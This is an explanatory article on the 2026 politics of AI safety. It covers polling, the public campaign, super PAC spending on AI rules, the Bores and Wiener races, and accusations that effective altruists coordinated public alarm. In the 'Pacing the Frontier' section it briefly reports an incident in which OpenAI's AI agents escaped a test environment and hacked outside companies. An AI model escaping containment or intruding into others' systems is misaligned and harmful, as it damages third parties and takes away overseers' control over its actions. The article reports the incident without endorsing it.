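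In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. It found that 69% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until someone had proved it safe. That was five points higher than in the first poll, four months earlier, but the institute had changed the wording and surveyed likely voters rather than the general public, and either change could account for the difference. The second poll also found that 80% preferred keeping humans in charge with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people would choose against "humans in charge", so the question probably overstates how firmly the public would support a particular law.

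Most people already wanted AI regulation. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found in 2025 that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. According to Transformer, existential risk came last in every demographic group. Open letters and videos may have contributed to the wider discontent with AI, but people were also seeing layoffs and chatbots first-hand. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes that discontent as an opportunity for the safety groups. By that account, public opinion did more to prompt the campaign than the campaign did to shape public opinion.

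Academic research on celebrity endorsements offers only modest encouragement. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (2013), the economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement won Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They compared places where her magazine and book club were more and less popular. But Winfrey was unusually trusted, and voters were choosing between two candidates with similar policies. A 2005 survey of young English-speaking Canadians by David Jackson and Thomas Darrow is more relevant to policy. They found that celebrity endorsements strengthened agreement with popular opinions and made unpopular ones somewhat easier to accept. Regulating AI is already popular, so these findings suggest that a famous supporter would mostly strengthen the views of people who already agree. Neither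 study covered AI policy or tested whether the effect lasted.

The Protect What's Human campaign began in five states, so a pollster could have gathered better evidence by asking the same questions there and in similar states before and after the advertisements ran. No such comparison appears to be public.

Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily lead them to act. In March 2026, after months of viral videos, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had been a Frame fellow, according to Transformer.

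### The argument over going public

Some people in AI safety think mass campaigning is a mistake. The commentator Anton Leicht argues that the field's best assets are its credibility with experts and the public's general sympathy for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could damage both. He also fears that a campaign that takes up everyone's complaints will eventually drop existential risk. Alex McCoy, who works to build left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. He thinks that people will march about jobs, surveillance and children, and that these concerns are symptoms of the same unaccountable power that worries the safety movement.

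Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is a critic from outside the movement. She thinks the large sums going to both camps have polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

A more serious risk is that frightening messages could encourage violence. After the petrol bomb attack on Altman's house in April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary talk by "doomers". The man police arrested had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. One alleged attacker can't discredit a view that millions of people hold peacefully, but campaigners can still choose their words with care. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with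 John Sherman, its director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

Leicht's fear that existential risk will be overlooked has some support in the alliance's achievements so far. Five days after the declaration, the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and creating a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The directive may help families in Florida, and it shows that a Republican governor will work with an AI safety group, but it does nothing to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

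## Super PACs and election spending on AI rules

Both sides of the argument over AI rules also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterms. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 House and Senate races, according to a tally cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Public First's publicly recorded donors are mainly Anthropic and people who work at AI companies, though critics often treat its money as effective altruist money.

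### How the money moves

In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. These limits don't apply to a super PAC, which can take unlimited sums from people and companies and spend unlimited sums on advertisements, provided it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate the advertisements with them. It has to report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

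A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after the section of the tax code that governs it, can also raise unlimited sums. It can give to a super PAC and do some election work itself, as long as that isn't its main activity. It generally doesn't have to name its donors, so if an investor gives $5 million to a nonprofit that later gives $5 million to a super PAC, the filings will normally show the nonprofit's name but not the investor's.

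Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) tied to two super PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to July filings reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Those filings don't show who originally gave the money.

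Leading the Future also has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its largest donors are public, but some of its spending is hard to follow. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that more than $30 million went through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

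The advertisements may not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from American Mission that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". Only a line about investing in Texas technology to defeat China hinted at the sponsor's interest. A super PAC wants its candidate to win and remember the help, and most voters care more about other issues. A survey by Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues.

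### Company money, staff money and effective altruist money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised and actual funding. By April 2026, it claimed that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) covers that month's filings). Public First, a nonprofit that started later, said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

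The table shows the main donations on record. The figures for AI company staff come from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that analysed FEC filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The investors' total comes from 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report from October. Meta's total comes from The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers*.

| Donor | Kind of money | Recipient | Amount |
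|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Company | Four super PACs active in state races | $65 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Investors | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Five Anthropic employees | Personal | Public First's super PAC | $2.2 million |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First's super PAC | $1 million |
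| Three OpenAI employees | Personal | Two committees supporting Alex Bores | $405,000 |
| A Google DeepMind engineer | Personal | Public First's super PAC | $250,000 |

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its second announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This restriction has less effect than it appears to, because if Public First Action can pay its policy staff with Anthropic's money, it can spend more of its other donations on elections. But those other donations were already large, at about $60 million of the $80 million that the group had raised by the end of June.

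Effective altruists very likely gave some of that $60 million, but nobody outside the organisation can say how much. FEC filings list donors' names and employers, but not their philosophies. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was one of the five employees who together gave $2.2 million. His job shows that he takes the dangers of AI seriously, but it doesn't establish that he is an effective altruist. He and his colleagues also have a financial interest in Anthropic, which makes their motives harder to judge than those of the OpenAI staff who gave to the same side.

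A clearer example of effective altruist money in an election came in 2022, when a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who was running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost the primary. Both men were effective altruists, and no comparable case has come to light in the 2026 filings.

Hollywood is almost absent from the reported spending. Mission Local names no entertainers among the donors, though it looked mainly at AI company staff and may have missed donations from actors. The entertainers who signed letters for SB 1047 and against superintelligence were evidently more willing to sign than to donate, at least in public.

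### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He had worked for the data company Palantir and co-authored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future made him its first major target.

By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then spent $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides kept raising their spending until the primary on 23 June. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the final totals at about $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

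Public First provided about $15 million of the $19 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Another committee, Dream NYC, received $790,000 from Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic, and $200,000 from an OpenAI employee. Forty-five people at Anthropic also gave $254,000 directly to Bores, and 16 at OpenAI gave him $86,000.

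Bores came a close second in a field of five to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policy as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future probably didn't decide the result. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Counting Bloomberg's money, the two sides spent nearly equal amounts, so the $19 million doesn't show that voters rejected an overwhelming campaign for Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for the RAISE Act, told Axios that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated because "they know they were not responsible for it" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin had an interest in saying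 so, but Leading the Future did stay unusually quiet.

The attack may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. The winner of the seat wants almost the same AI rules as Bores, who told The Intercept that the fight "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to anger at the spending against candidates who favour regulation.

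Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to fear writing AI laws without the industry's approval, while Public First wants them to know it will defend them if they write such laws. The threat works only if politicians expect it to be repeated, but in a report that Encode AI republished, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on this scale.

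### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The first $25 million arrived. The group told *The New York Times* in February that the rest would come by the end of March, but it never did. (Mission Local also credits the Brockmans with $50 million in donations, but that figure includes money for MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump.)

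Brockman had described the gift as personal, but many of his employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports from internal messages that on 1 June the company's chief strategy officer showed staff a blog post, not yet published, which said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

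The timing supports Lovely's view that employees forced the change. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the withdrawal as following a wider backlash, including more than $200,000 in donations from OpenAI staff to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, and an open letter from about 100 Democratic campaign workers. But the donations became public in July and the letter in September, after Brockman had told his staff that he was stopping. He may also have had other reasons, since he had said in May that he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

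Nobody has shown that effective altruists organised the pressure. OpenAI's researchers are expensive to replace and many of them worry about AI, so they had their own reason to press the company and the leverage to do it. The withdrawal did little to change the elections, because Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

### The results in November

Each network had backed only one losing candidate before the general election. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. The one who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. Think Big had spent more than $1 million supporting him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $1 million opposing him (Fortune 2026). Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

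A super PAC can easily build such a record by backing candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The AI networks mostly stayed away from close races in the autumn. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but Sledge calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Data centres had become so unpopular that an AI company's support could hurt a candidate. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day.

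Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where its affiliates spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI bill. Public First also spent $960,000 helping a Republican win his primary in Alabama, but he lost in November.

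These results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety. Democrats did very well across the country, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by either network lost. Rutinel might easily have won without Public First, and Graham might have lost even without being associated with data centres.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also won. He will succeed Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed that bill and endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Chan's campaign accused him of having "cozied up to Big AI", and Gazetteer SF reports that Public First spent $500,000 to support him. By the end of June, 34 Anthropic employees had given him about $200,000, 17 OpenAI employees $93,000 and four people at Google DeepMind $19,000. People worried about AI had also urged one another online to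 donate to him. One appeal included a warning that donating could affect readers' chances of a career in the federal government.

The documented AI safety money, roughly $800,000, was a small part of Wiener's support. In *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, Zhou and Gilman (2026) count at least $18 million spent to support him and $5 million to support Chan. Property developers and other technology donors had their own reasons to back him. For example, The Intercept (2026) notes that his opposition to a tax on billionaires matched the priorities of two top donors to a super PAC supporting him. He would very probably have won without any money from AI companies or their staff.

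### Whether safety rules would favour Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stoking fear of AI to capture its regulators. He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups. The industry's super PACs similarly argue that safety rules would protect Anthropic from competition. Kovacevich believes Leading the Future wouldn't exist if Anthropic hadn't promoted such laws.

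Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 and has backed transparency laws in several states. By July 2026 it wanted much stricter rules that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit to independent evaluation and would let governments fine companies and slow or block the release of dangerous models. It opposes any federal law that would override state rules without replacing them with stronger safeguards.

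Anthropic and a few companies of similar size would bear most of the cost of these rules. California's SB 53, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep start-ups out of the market. A power to block releases might even have affected Anthropic first, since in 2026 it limited its Mythos Preview model to a small group of cyber defenders because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

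Rules can also help Anthropic in less obvious ways. A company that already tests its models thoroughly can meet a testing requirement more cheaply than a rival that doesn't. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and action against companies that train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Both measures would hold back Chinese developers, whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's. The commercial benefit to Anthropic is clear, though many people in Washington want the same controls for military reasons.

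Google, Meta and OpenAI all fought SB 1047, so such rules evidently don't suit large AI companies in general. The narrower charge, that the rules favour Anthropic over its big rivals, is harder to dismiss. Molly White, who tracks the spending, told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". But staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had nothing to gain from helping a competitor, gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to the same side as Anthropic. Their donations suggest at least some of the support for these rules is sincere.

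Anthropic replied to the charge when it announced its first donation. Its preferred policies, Anthropic (2026) wrote, would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. That accurately describes the state laws it has supported, but the reply doesn't address the export controls, which appear in the same announcement. Dario Amodei had been more conciliatory a week after Sacks's attack. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he stressed how much he agreed with Vice President JD Vance about the benefits of AI.

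The large companies' positions have since moved closer together. Yildirim reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was backing two bipartisan bills to require independent audits of AI companies, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly setting up a body to write safety standards. Such a body would be closer to textbook regulatory capture than anything Anthropic did in 2024, because three market leaders would be agreeing on standards that their smaller competitors may have to meet.

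Some critics accuse Anthropic both of serving effective altruism and of using safety as a cover for profit. A company can have mixed motives, but evidence for one of these accusations tends to weaken the other. If Anthropic gave its $40 million to gain a commercial advantage, the donation was ordinary corporate politics and is not evidence of effective altruist influence. Effective altruist ideas may well have influenced its leaders if they gave the money because they fear a catastrophe, but in that case they weren't using safety as a cover for profit.

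## The charge of hidden coordination

Some critics who object to the movement's money also argue that effective altruists organised much of the public alarm about AI in 2026 and hid their part in it.

The most persuasive version of this charge relies on shared funding and social ties rather than secret meetings. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund support many of the groups that study the dangers of AI, advise officials about them and campaign on them. When something alarming happens, a researcher at one group explains it, another group organises a letter, a third briefs a senator and a fourth sponsors a video. A voter who hears from all four may think they are independent, even though they share donors, conferences and friends. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, also invested in Anthropic, so public alarm about AI could benefit that company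 as well as the groups' cause.

Some sympathisers accept part of the charge. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA Global conference in New York in October. He said that without the pioneers of AI safety, "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He was probably exaggerating, but if he is even half right, a small network did a great deal to get people to take the danger seriously.

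Critics tend to treat three claims as one: that the groups coordinate, that they conceal it, and that the concern about AI is therefore not real. There is good evidence of coordination and some evidence of concealment, but neither would show that AI is safe.

### Who makes the charge

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It appeared in October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The article has a clear political slant, but it links to public records for most of its claims.

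*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, from the right-wing newsletter The Dossier, accuses the campaign group Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement. It mixes some specific reporting with a good deal of polemic about censorship.

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build machines as generally capable as people. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was part of an organised media strategy. He calls his post "quickly-assembled" and credits his son with the first leads. He opposes the movement and the post is commentary, though he says which of his facts are uncertain.

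Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has spent years cataloguing the donors behind AI safety groups. She openly criticizes the movement, and her expertise is in how the media cover technology.

The Trump administration is the most powerful of these critics but has offered the least evidence. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, Forlini reports, and his under secretary Emil Michael called their ideology "dangerous". A White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a dig at its work on animal welfare. These attacks on effective altruists' beliefs don't help establish who organised anything. David Sacks came closer to a factual claim when he described organisations tied to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing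 for tougher regulation.

The officials also have a policy to defend, and attacking an obscure philosophy is easier than arguing with the public's worries about AI. Forlini explains that the administration wants to avoid regulation because it fears losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI companies have lifted.

Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He also denied that effective altruism is the same as AI safety, and pointed out that global health has received much more of the movement's money for years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. The lack of a leader makes central command unlikely, but people who know each other can still coordinate.

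### OpenAI's subpoenas

The most forceful attempt to expose hidden backers came from OpenAI. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought an OpenAI subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit at the time, and Encode had filed a brief opposing the company's plan to restructure. Calvin disclosed the subpoena in October. He wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate supporters of California's SB 53.

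Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's decision to side with Musk raised fair questions about who was funding the group, and described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk was behind its work. OpenAI had subpoenaed several other nonprofits that criticised it, including The Midas Project. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk was funding him, he would have answered "man I wish". Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great".

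OpenAI was entitled to ask whether its opponent in court was paying its critics, but messages to legislators about a separate bill have little to do with that question. The episode also shows how easily an accusation of secret control can move from one suspect to another. In 2025 OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind Encode. A year later Wang made a similar accusation against effective altruists, and Musk was among those calling the alarm about AI a plot.

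### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter's signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. Notebookcheck stresses that nobody was asking for a stop. Wang describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, which is more than the signatories asked for. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text, which warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research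 and that society "may need the option to buy time".

*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the list of signatories saved on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

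The table follows Wang's chain from the letter to effective altruism.

| Alleged link | What the record shows | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter | The letter itself credited both with "organizational support" | Documented, and disclosed from the start |
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, is an effective altruist | EA Forum account since 2015, talk at EA Global in 2016, director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | Declared adherent, through the Longview post |
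| Hedley has a link to FTX's money | FTX's Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million, but collapsed in 2022 | No personal link |
| Hedley has a link to Coefficient Giving | He advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient | Indirect funding tie |
| Steven Adler, Guidelight's founder, is an effective altruist | He worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | Weak |
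| Adler has a link to Anthropic | He gave money to Jobs and Democracy PAC | Coalition partner |
| Encode has effective altruist funders | It lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters | Funding tie, disclosed |

The strongest link is Hedley's position at Longview, which advises donors on reducing long-term risks. Given that position, it is fair to say that a declared effective altruist helped to run the letter. The FTX link is much weaker. Hedley became a director at Longview in 2024, more than a year after the Future Fund collapsed, so the grant is not evidence of anything about him.

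The case against Adler is weak. Wang calls Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a "fellow effective altruist", but Crawford is best known for promoting "progress studies", whose followers want faster technological progress and often argue with effective altruists about AI. Adler's donation went to a super PAC that supports Democrats who favour AI safeguards. Wang traces the super PAC's money to Public First and says that Anthropic is Public First's main funder. By the end of June, however, Anthropic had provided less than a quarter of what Public First said it had raised. Adler was also giving money to the super PAC, not receiving it, so his donation is good evidence of his politics but no evidence that Anthropic directed him.

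Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation of how they could reach so many people inside AI companies.

Wang also finds it suspicious that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's contributors and first among Obernolte's. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates, so these rankings combine donations from employees and from political committees that employees fund. The donations connect both members to Anthropic's staff, but not to effective altruism. The speed isn't very surprising either, since Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one and legislators often keep a draft ready until the news makes it timely.

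Wang is probably right that people planned the letter in advance. Drafting a text, agreeing it with senior people at four competing companies and collecting more than a thousand signatures would have been hard to do in a week. But if the organisers began before 21 July, they didn't invent the letter to exploit the incident. The idea was also already public, because on 4 June Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development.

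The signatories had a reason to act together that was unrelated to deception. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and an employee can lose a job by speaking up alone. These risks favoured a joint letter, which somebody had to organise. Without Guidelight and Encode, the letter would probably have come later or with fewer names. The two small nonprofits are much less likely to have persuaded OpenAI's chief scientist to worry about a technology he helps to build.

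The method of tracing people through old jobs and donors is also too broad. The standard that Wang applies to Hedley's FTX link would place the *Stanford Review*, which published Wang's investigation, in the network too, because its co-founder Thiel was once the lead donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes him as writing that neither company "is acting responsibly". He accused them of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". His seven posts received 169 million views within five days.

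*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, quickly called for action. Parker Thayer, a researcher known for his work at the conservative Capital Research Center, saw the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". He had found that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" shared the posts in the first minutes, when shares do most to increase their reach on X. He added that these people belong to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. Musk replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been laid long before. If so, Musk contributed to it, because he was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute and signed its call for a pause.

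Goertzel's argument is mostly about Coxon's past, and Thayer's about how the posts spread.

| Alleged link | What the record shows | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in London in 2021 | Goertzel reports it; the college teaches "political technology" | Not an effective altruist post |
| Newspeak House took effective altruist money | Goertzel says it "reportedly" had grants from two of the movement's funds | Indirect funding tie, unconfirmed |
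| Good Ventures gave Coxon $20,159 in 2022 | The scholarship scheme existed; the award to him is unconfirmed | Direct funding tie, if true |
| 80,000 Hours encouraged people like him to join AI companies | The charity gave that advice publicly for years | No evidence that he followed it |
| Safety campaigners shared his posts early | Thayer's analysis of the first minutes | Shared views; planning unproven |
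| He resigned close to the launch of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence | Both happened in September | Suggestive at most |
| He wants to work in advocacy | He told *TIME* so | Documented and public |

The scholarship is the most important link, because it would mean that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation supported Coxon before he worked on advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* reproduces the details of what is apparently the right grant, a 2022 scheme of about $4.83 million over two years for people at the start of their careers, but doesn't name the recipients. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, confirms that the foundation gave individuals money for travel, study or similar purposes. The claim about Coxon himself comes from the Capital Research Center's reading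 of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".

If the award is real, it would suggest that Coxon already cared about the long-term future before he joined OpenAI. That would contradict the popular story of a programmer who suddenly became frightened by his work. But the scheme had enough money for about 240 awards of that size, so receiving one wouldn't make somebody an agent of the foundation. It wouldn't make Coxon insincere either, and Goertzel himself thinks his fears are "heartfelt".

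Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company were due. This is strong evidence against greed as a motive but weaker evidence against planning, since a committed campaigner might accept the loss in exchange for good timing.

Other people who build AI have also supported Coxon's claims. He wrote that people in the field sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree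 with him," and then published a plan to continue building AI.

According to Ough, sceptics suspect that the companies welcome such fears because they excite investors and make regulatory capture easier. But ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Coxon said publicly that the company was behaving irresponsibly, and few companies would choose to advertise themselves that way.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI over safety in 2024 offers a rough test of how much the early sharing mattered. Leike was much better known in the field than Coxon, and the same community could share his posts. According to paddo, Coxon's posts drew 28 times as many views, which would put Leike's at about 6 million. The safety groups had grown since 2024, and X's algorithm may have changed, but a friendly network can't be the whole reason for a difference that large. People were probably also more willing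 to listen after a summer of alarming news.

To prove that the network staged the resignation, critics would need evidence such as messages showing that campaigners knew about it beforehand or helped write the posts. Early sharing of the posts is weak evidence, because people who worry about AI are the most likely to follow an AI researcher and repeat what he says.

### Why shared funders prove little

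Both chains rely heavily on common donors. How strongly this suggests coordination depends on how often two unconnected groups would have a donor in common anyway.

If a field has three large funders, and each group has an even chance of getting money from each of them, independently of everyone else, then the chance that a particular funder supports both of two groups is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The chance that none of the three supports both is 0.75³, or about 42%. Two groups chosen at random would therefore share at least one funder about 58% of the time, even if they had never spoken to each other. Among ten such groups, about 26 of the 45 possible pairs would share a funder.

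Critics are even more likely to find a shared funder when they trace people instead of groups. If two people have each worked for three organisations in this field, and a particular funder has a 50% chance of having supported any one of them, the chance that it has supported at least one of a person's three employers is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The chance that it has done so for both people is about 77%. With three such funders, the chance of finding at least one in common is almost 99%, so a shared funder is unsurprising.

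A shared funder is still some evidence of coordination. Suppose a critic starts with a 20% suspicion that two groups coordinate, and assumes that groups which coordinate always share a funder, while groups which don't share one half the time. Finding a shared funder should then raise the suspicion to about 33%. These numbers are invented, and real funders don't choose grantees at random. A shared funder would be stronger evidence in a field with hundreds of donors, but AI safety has long depended on a handful.

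*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the July incident at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. A critic can accurately link Redwood, through Coefficient, to the institute that Hedley advises, but this doesn't show that Redwood's researchers ever discussed the letter with him. OpenAI itself had also disclosed the incident, and it had strong commercial reasons not to exaggerate it.

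Shared funding may also lead groups to think alike without any coordination. That is a reasonable criticism of the field, but it is different from the charge of a staged panic.

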